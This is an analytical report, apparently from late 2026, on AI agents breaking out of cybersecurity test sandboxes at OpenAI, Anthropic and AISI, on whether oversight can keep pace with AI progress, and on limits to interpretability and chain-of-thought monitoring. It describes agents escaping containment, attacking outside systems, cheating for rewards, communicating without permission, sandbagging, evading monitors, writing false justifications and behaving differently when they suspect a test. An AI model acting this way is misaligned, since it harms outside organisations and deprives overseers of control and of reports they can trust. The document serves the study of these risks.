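The earliest of these incidents happened in April, three months before the Hugging Face breach. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* had treated that breach as the first known case of its kind. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, when the first signs appeared in the transcripts, and identified all three incidents the next day. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The public library's security systems had already removed the package.

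### How severe and how persistent the cases were

The known harm in each case falls well within "deviation" on the scale of Stix and colleagues. The cases differ more in persistence, meaning how hard they were to interrupt.

| Case | Severity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Deviation: private data and credentials taken | Moderate: agents regained access after OpenAI rebuilt the service |
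| AISI's test | Deviation: no harm found | Low: staff ended all runs within an hour of the alert |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Deviation: credentials taken and live data exposed | Low: the runs ended without any special effort, although the earliest breach stayed hidden for about three months |

These judgements about persistence are rough because the scale does not measure it separately. By contrast, the Hugging Face breach could reach level 4 out of 5 on the warning scale of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, because it did measurable harm.

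None of the cases meets the strict definition in the International AI Safety Report, because people regained control without unbearable losses. OpenAI could probably have halted its agents on any day in early July if its leaders had known they needed to. Wiener had warned that people might be able to stop a machine but not know that they needed to.

### Ordinary security failures or unintended goals

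Some observers see the Hugging Face breach as a familiar kind of security failure. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Küsters argues in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face* that the risk comes from the freedom of action people give a model rather than from the model itself. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

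Much of the evidence supports this view. Every case arose in a test that rewards breaking into computers, with safeguards off, and often the agent could not solve the task as intended. OpenAI and Anthropic both say the protections on their public products would have caught or blocked the conduct, though this is their own assessment. Many of the faults also have obvious remedies. Testers can check that a sandbox is sealed and a task is solvable, specify which targets are off limits, and monitor runs as they happen.

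The other view is that the agents were pursuing goals nobody intended, and that better containment would leave those goals in place. OpenAI blames misalignment as well as security. It found that the agents cheated for rewards, persisted with seemingly impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and training then reinforced the cheating. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the breach "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, and said it might be the last.

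Anthropic moved towards this view within a month. In July, it judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. By 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) had added two alignment problems to the operational one. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

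Anthropic also tested whether rewarding cheating in training could lead to such conduct. Researchers trained a model on 80 tasks from real training runs that a model could pass by cheating, then put it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce agents that attack outside systems, although the experiment was done only in simulation. Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training is the only cause.

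Better containment would have prevented the harm in all these cases, so the first view is right about the immediate remedy. But OpenAI improved its containment in early July, and the agents found another way out within about a day. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, a single weakness that one of them finds and shares is enough to defeat containment. Containment also doesn't change what the next set of agents will attempt.

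Saying that agents have their own goals can imply more than the evidence supports. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test that people had set them. Some crashed or ended their own runs in experiments that could only help other agents, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. The transcripts fit a narrower claim, that training produced agents willing to break limits they recognised to get a score for themselves or for one another. That is still misalignment, and it is a serious problem in any system with access to other people's computers.

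### The UN panel's position

On 21 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published an advance unedited version of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief mainly assesses facts that others had established, drawing on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel accepts both views of the incident. Its default interpretation is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. Its graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they have done.

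Bengio said that the three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel nevertheless calls the breach a warning of one possible route to loss of control. It does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing, but it does not treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. It argues that stopping the agents this time does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

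The panel's refusal to give a probability is reasonable, because the published figures could not support one. Anthropic found six breaches in 141,006 runs, while AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122. The second rate is almost 2,000 times the first, partly because the reviewers counted different things and partly because the tests differed so much. Neither rate is a good guide to how agents behave in ordinary use, with safeguards on and tasks they can complete.

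The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because investigators can study only those that someone noticed. OpenAI's agents caused an outage, and AISI's set off a traffic alert. Quieter agents might have gone unnoticed, as Anthropic's did for months without trying to hide.

Greater capability could make AI agents safer or more dangerous. Of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped when it discovered that its target was real, but Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The panel finds that greater capability can help misaligned systems spot loopholes and hide their actions. The METR and Redwood investigation could not settle the question because its agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

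The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its work but are not confident they would have detected any.

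## Whether oversight can keep up with rapid AI progress

The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to leave most of their analysis to an AI model. Overseers everywhere may end up in this position if AI systems improve faster than people can learn to test and restrain them. The argument that they will has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The capability of AI systems grows fast.
2. Testing methods, safeguards and laws take a roughly fixed time to develop.
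3. People can control a system only if their methods match its current capability.
4. The gap between capability and control therefore widens.

The conclusion does not quite follow. Suppose overseers' methods always suit the best systems of L months ago, and capability doubles every d months. Today's systems are 2^(L/d) times as capable as the systems those methods suit. With a lag of eight months and a doubling time of four months, the factor is four, and it will still be four next year. The gap does grow when measured in hours of work. Overseers whose methods suit one-hour tasks face systems that can do four-hour tasks, and later, when their methods suit 16-hour tasks, they face systems that can do 64-hour tasks. But overseers who have always coped with a fourfold gap might continue to cope.

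The factor itself grows only if overseers become slower or progress speeds up. Halving the doubling time squares the factor, turning four into 16, so it is important to know whether AI progress is accelerating or just fast.

### How METR measures progress

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known measure of progress, the time horizon. The paper came from METR, the evaluator involved in the Hugging Face investigation. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

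METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then tries each task six times. Researchers fit a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon (the value of t at which P is one half), and k sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer.

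A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The experts are also new to each project, so someone who already knew it would often need much less time.

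### Four months, seven months or neither

METR first estimated that the time horizon doubles every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on more tasks, and the growth trend changed. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculates from these estimates that the horizon now grows about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. That means it doubles every three to four months, down from every seven to eight. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months.

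AISI has found a similar change in its own cybersecurity tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the doubling time at roughly eight months at most. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the figure had fallen below five months by February 2026, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. AISI used METR's method on different tasks, so the two results are only partly independent.

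The faster pace may not last. The forum post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computing power. Developers have recently raised that share quickly, but they cannot keep doing so.

Doublings of the time horizon may also not all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost regularly with task length, so recent doublings, which start from several hours, are probably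 easier to compare with one another than with earlier ones.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no existing measure gives AI capability a scale with equal steps, as Celsius does for temperature. If he is right, nobody can say how fast capability as such is growing. But overseers mainly need to know which particular things a system can do, such as getting out of a sandbox, and a test can show that without a general scale.

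### Measuring at the limit

METR (2026) noted in its progress report for February that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. Once models could complete nearly all of these tasks, it became hard to tell from the results which model was most capable.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that in January, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours, she predicted about 24 hours for the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, the two ends of that interval are more than a year of progress apart. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

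Longer tasks are expensive to make. To time a 40-hour task, METR must pay an expert for a week's work, and it needs more than one attempt for a good average. For some tasks it relies on experts' guesses instead. Running the finished test on a new model takes one to two weeks, but building the test takes much longer. Each new task also requires more human work as models become more capable. The premise that testing methods take a fixed time to develop is therefore too optimistic in this case.

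METR released a new version in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. Developers can train a model to code by automatically checking whether its code works, but no program can check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

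### AI systems that help build their successors

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, with less and less human involvement. It could make already fast progress accelerate. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that a company with an AI system as good as its best researchers could run thousands of copies, and each generation could help design the next. In interviews, AI researchers estimated that progress might become two to 20 times as fast. OpenAI warned in 2023 that such a speedup could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

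The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main result, that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

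According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain. METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, making the past year look better than it was. But progress could accelerate further if AI takes over more research tasks.

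Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave governments relying on one organisation's reading of data that its own researchers found hard to interpret.

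The estimate also depends on which models it includes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that only six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR explained that its own figure was higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer, unreleased models. People who can see only released models will therefore notice an acceleration late.

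Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures in informal polls, where users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if staff did half the work of developing a model 12 times as fast and the other half at the old speed, development overall would be only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, development would be only twice as fast.

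OpenAI's figures also show heavy use of AI with people still in charge. Its research organisation gets 3.1 days of work from agents for each day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The rate varied greatly with the type of work, at 79 per cent for tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 per cent for those that involved launching one.

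### The AI Security Institute's letter

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, the UK's prime minister, that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They prefaced this conclusion with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also wrote that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

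The next day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. This was a stronger claim than the conclusion he had quoted, in which AISI's directors described a possibility they were very unsure about. Still, few people outside the AI companies are better placed to judge than the directors, whose institute has tested more than 30 frontier systems.

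The letter makes firmer claims about the present. It states that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German summary from HeadTopics, also reports the letter's point that no known method can fully ensure that models always act as their developers intend. These claims do not depend on forecasts of how fast AI will improve. The limitations would remain if progress stopped, although researchers would then have time to work on them.

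### How long oversight takes

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how far behind even a well-informed overseer can be. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic published another report in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more models.

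Other forms of oversight can move faster. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get around the safeguards of the better-protected one. It still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Governments can also act quickly in an emergency. In June, Anthropic had to switch off two models within days of releasing them because of an order from the US Commerce Department. But such orders use existing powers, whereas new duties take years to introduce and can be delayed.

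The European Union's AI Act, for example, was to impose duties on many high-risk AI systems from August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed these by 16 months, to December 2027. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will double four times during the delay, and models will be able to complete tasks 16 times as long. If it doubles every seven months, the tasks will be about five times as long. The same calculation applies to shorter delays, including the six weeks by which Anthropic is postponing the next stage of developing its latest model, according to the Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

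| Period | Growth in task length, doubling every four months | Growth in task length, doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| From Anthropic's July models to METR's review (16 weeks) | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| From METR's warning about its tasks to the new version (28 weeks) | 3 times | 1.9 times |
| The EU's postponement (16 months) | 16 times | 5 times |

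On this calculation, the EU's duties will first apply to systems very different from those lawmakers knew when they agreed the delay. The doubling time is disputed, and a three-month difference in it changes the result more than threefold. Both figures assume that the trend continues.

Task length does not measure danger, so these figures do not mean that AI systems will be 16 times, or five times, as dangerous. A model that can do a longer accounting job may be no harder to control. Danger can also grow faster than task length when a model acquires one critical ability. Between 2023 and 2025, models' success rate in AISI's tests of copying themselves to other computers rose from 5 to 60 per cent, although AISI had no evidence at the time of models trying this spontaneously.

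A legal duty can also remain useful as models improve. If the law requires a bank to let a person review its automated decisions, the requirement makes sense whether the software can handle one-hour or 16-hour tasks. Laws go out of date when they name particular tests or fix thresholds that new models soon pass. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by stating the aim in the law and leaving the technical tests to an agency that can update them, if the agency has the staff. The US counterpart of AISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget.

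### Whether methods of control must match capability

Some limits on AI systems can work even if they are simpler than the systems they constrain. A model without the password to a payments system cannot send a payment, however well it writes code, unless it can steal the password or persuade somebody to help. The premise that methods must match current capability is too strong for controls of this kind, which only need to be too hard for the system to defeat.

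As AI systems become more capable, they can get past more of the safeguards meant to contain them. OpenAI's agents found a new way out of their sandbox about a day after the company had rebuilt it. Faster work also makes control harder, because people have less time to intervene. If an agent completes in three hours what takes a person two days, a supervisor who checks its work each evening will discover a mistake only after the agent has done a great deal of further work that depends on it.

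Other methods depend much more on how capable the system is. A reviewer can't judge whether a long proof or a large program is sound without understanding it or having a trustworthy tool to check it. Evaluators also need tests hard enough to reveal what a new model can do, and METR struggled to produce them for much of 2026. So the premise holds well for judging a system's work and assessing its abilities, but less well for limiting its access. A regulator who doubts that the tests will keep up has good reason to rely more on limits on the system's access.

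### Laboratory results and real work

One objection is that laboratory tests make AI look more capable than it is in use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares METR's benchmark with data from inside AI companies. On the benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person four hours. On real work, Naam finds that models reach that rate only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Part of the gap in task length arises because METR times experts who are new to the project, and an insider may be up to ten times as fast. But Naam calculates that the usual extrapolations overstate real task lengths by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google, which is more than the difference in timing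 can explain.

Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of what AI can do in a company, but it does not show that progress on real tasks is slow. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. The length of task they could complete at a 23 per cent success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. Progress may well be slower at the 80 per cent success rate Naam looks at.

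An AI system has to be highly reliable before an employer can replace staff with it, but an overseer trying to prevent a break-in has to worry about much lower success rates, because one success in thousands of runs can be enough.

People who regard AI as an ordinary technology expect adoption outside the laboratories to be slow. This would help regulators of institutions such as hospitals and banks, who would have a decade to learn if adoption took a decade. It would not help with systems that can cause harm before anyone buys them. For example, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

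### Whether safety research can speed up as well

AI can also help people who work on safety. If it doubled the speed of both AI development and oversight, the lag L and the doubling time d would both halve, and the factor 2^(L/d) would stay the same. The factor would change only if AI sped up one more than the other.

OpenAI reports that the working time its researchers devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, as the company hired staff and existing researchers changed fields. Growth picked up after the Hugging Face breach. This is a real shift in priorities, but working time is a poor measure of what the research achieves. Three days after OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed.

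Early results from METR suggest that AI currently speeds up the building of models more than the building of tests for them, though these results may soon be out of date. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Good safety research often requires judgement to decide what to test and to recognise a misleading result. Other safety work is easier to check. An agent that finds a hole in a sandbox can prove it by getting through, and AI can search transcripts that nobody has time to read.

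Legislation may not keep pace with AI progress even if safety research does, because AI assistance cannot make a parliament deliberate four times as fast or give a company four times as long to comply with a new rule.

### When feedback sustains itself

Recursive self-improvement can run away only if AI speeds up research enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of each new advance. Suppose the next doubling of capability needs 1.5 times as much research as the last one. If better AI makes research only 1.3 times as fast, the next doubling takes about 15 per cent longer, and progress slows. If it makes research twice as fast, the doubling takes 25 per cent less time, and repeating that step would make progress ever faster.

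Nobody has shown that the second case applies today. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and McCandlish summarises METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. OpenAI calls people "a core part" of its research. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. If spending is the main cause, progress will slow when spending slows.

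METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, and saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon contribute more to it. However, its researchers changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and are not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outside experts cannot examine the evidence most relevant to whether the feedback will sustain itself.

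Oversight can fall further behind even while people still run AI research. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the time horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the capabilities index that METR's figure adapts. If that rule holds and the index rises 1.9 times as fast, the time horizon doubles in just over half the time. After a single, lasting speed-up of that size, the time horizon would grow about 14-fold during an oversight lag in which it used to grow fourfold.

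## What cannot be seen inside AI models and the companies that build them

Secrecy like Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment is one source of opacity, the inability of those who must oversee a system to find out how it works or why it acts. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), whose examples were a spam filter and a program that reads handwritten digits, Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity:

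- *Secrecy* is deliberate. A company or public body conceals how its system works, to protect its trade secrets or to stop people from gaming the system.
- *Lack of expertise* keeps people from understanding a system even if someone hands them the code and the documentation.
- *Mismatch* is the gap between how a model computes, with enormous numbers of values at once, and how people reason, with a few concepts at a time. It defeats experts too.

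When a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant may not find out why because the bank won't tell him, because he cannot follow the technical answer, or because even the programmers cannot put the calculation into terms a person could follow. All three can be true of the same system, and removing one may leave the others. For example, a developer can end the secrecy about a model's weights by publishing them, but even an expert cannot tell from them why the model gave a particular answer.

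Each remedy therefore reaches only part of the problem:

| Remedy | Secrecy | Lack of expertise | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing data, test results and incident reports | Yes | No | No |
| Confidential access for evaluators | Yes, but only for the evaluators | No | No |
| Hiring and training experts | No | Yes | No |
| Interpretability research | No | No | Partly |
| Reading a model's chain of thought | No | Partly, because it is in ordinary language | Partly |

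### Why developers cannot read their own models

In ordinary software, a programmer can find and change the line of code that sets an interest rate, but a language model has no such line. It turns a question into long lists of numbers and combines these with its weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every possible next token. The developer can look up any of these numbers. But reading 100 billion weights at one per second would take an engineer more than 3,000 years and reveal very little, because a weight has meaning only in combination with others.

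Training improves a model's output but does not make its inner workings easy to understand. Models represent more concepts than they have internal units, so one unit may respond to several unrelated things while a single concept is spread over many units. Engineers who alter a few units to remove one behaviour may damage other behaviours.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), titled the first part of his essay *An Alien Mind* "Intellect we don't fully understand".

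### What interpretability research can read

Interpretability researchers try to work out how the calculations inside a model produce its behaviour. In one common method, they train a second program to break the model's internal activity down into patterns called features, each of which corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a city or a rhyme. They trace how these features influence one another, then switch some off to see whether the output changes as expected.

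Researchers at Anthropic applied this method to a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). When the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before the line began, and the line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. The model had evidently chosen the rhyme in advance, although it produces only one token at a time. The intervention is good evidence of this because it shows that the features helped cause the output rather than merely accompanying it.

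The same research showed why it is risky to rely on a model's explanation of itself. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two calculations in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which it had learned to describe but had not used.

The method gave the researchers a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work, and an agent may produce many thousands of words in a single run. The second program also captures only part of the model's activity, so a search that finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Interpretability can help investigators test a particular suspicion about a model, but an evaluator would need much stronger results than these to declare a model safe.

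### Reading the chain of thought

Overseers currently learn more from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads this reasoning and a record of the agent's actions, and flags anything suspicious for a person to check. The METR and Redwood investigators relied on chains of thought to find out why agents had attacked Hugging Face.

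*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several organisations, describes monitoring a model's written reasoning as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. It urges developers to consider how their design decisions might affect this monitoring. The method works best when the model cannot solve a hard problem without using the text as working memory, and when it is poor at adjusting the text to suit a reader. If either condition fails, the text reveals much less.

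For a while the second condition seemed to hold. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at controlling their reasoning text, and called this reassuring. Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its system card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, reports "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models.

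OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to do badly on an evaluation on purpose (sandbagging), it could do so without detection. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

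Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, so it concerns what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI adds that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but Astra would also receive fewer flags if it hid more of its misbehaviour. The figure is convincing only to the extent that the flags were based on the model's actions rather than its reasoning text. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

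The decline will probably continue. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), researchers measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Models that predicted text better after pre-training, or had certain changes to their architecture, could do more reasoning unwritten. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the text. Developers use all of these to make models more capable. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that as models grow more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

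Some safety experts worry most about model architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which send information through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more work between one written token and the next. The experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until a model's reasoning steps become completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

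Other researchers have tried to reverse the decline. Penalising a model whenever its reasoning shows bad intentions can teach it to leave the intentions out of the text and keep the behaviour. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an additional stage of training that uses no monitor. It rewards a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its own output, measured as mutual information, the amount by which reading the text reduces uncertainty about what the model will produce. The method improved monitorability in all three models tested whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor by earlier training. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not been impaired in this way.

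These results show that developers do not have to accept the decline as inevitable. But they come from models prepared for an experiment, so a frontier developer would still need to test whether the extra training works on a model like Astra and how much it reduces performance.

### When more text misleads the monitor

A monitor given a model's full reasoning can do worse than one given only its actions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulated security exercise in which the UK's AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations committed by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it received only the record of actions, and 51 per cent when it also received the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of cases nor a reason for the difference. Perhaps the agent's reasoning contained plausible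 excuses, and a monitor from the same family of models was prone to accept them.

Earlier experiments had shown that models can write such excuses. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often made up a false justification. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since argued that requiring a model to mention the hint is too strict a test, because a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, other measures counted as faithful more than half of the explanations that had failed this test.

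Exame also reports tests in which reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems they had missed in the actions alone. Reading it therefore helps in some settings and does harm in others, and nobody can yet reliably tell these settings apart. Until they can, a cautious overseer would run one monitor on the actions alone and another on the actions and the reasoning, and investigate whatever either flags. This catches more violations but also raises more false alarms.

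### Models that recognise a test

An evaluator can test a model's behaviour without understanding its weights, by putting it in a tempting situation and watching what it does. This works only if the model behaves in use as it did in the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption.

In Volkswagen's diesel scandal, software in the cars detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced emissions until the test was over. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. It may recognise a test from details such as an invented company whose employees have oddly perfect names, or an obstacle that seems designed to tempt it.

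In November 2026, OpenAI examined how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. According to Exame, they did so in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one evaluation, depending on the model, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real sessions OpenAI examined from Codex, its coding agent. These figures cover only suspicions the models wrote down. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's latest system card, notes that GPT-6 Astra could also recognise tests silently, and quotes OpenAI's finding that that model's successor showed more signs of such awareness.

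A simple formula shows how far a test can mislead. Let a be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, m its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and n its rate when it does not. The overall rate of misbehaviour is then:

am + (1 − a)n

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs when it suspects a test and in 10 per cent when it does not. If it suspects a test in 80 per cent of test runs, the evaluator will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.8 per cent. If it suspects a test in only 10 per cent of real sessions, users will face a rate of 9.1 per cent, more than three times as high.

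Tests can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how an evaluator will score them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The researchers think this is partly because of what a model believes the test is for. For instance, a model that thinks an exercise measures hacking skill may treat a warning as part of the puzzle.

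The models that did better in OpenAI's tests still tended to do better in real use, so developers can use such tests to choose between two versions of a model. But a regulator usually needs to know how often a given model will misbehave once people are using it, and the tests predict that poorly.

Evaluation awareness also makes a low score on a test of dangerous abilities ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or may have held back. One outside evaluator found large improvements in GPT-6.2 Astra's results on biological tests, while others found smaller gains or declines. Mowshowitz's best guess is that the model was in effect sandbagging, but ordinary differences between the tests might explain the results just as well. Evaluators have no reliable way to tell which explanation is right.

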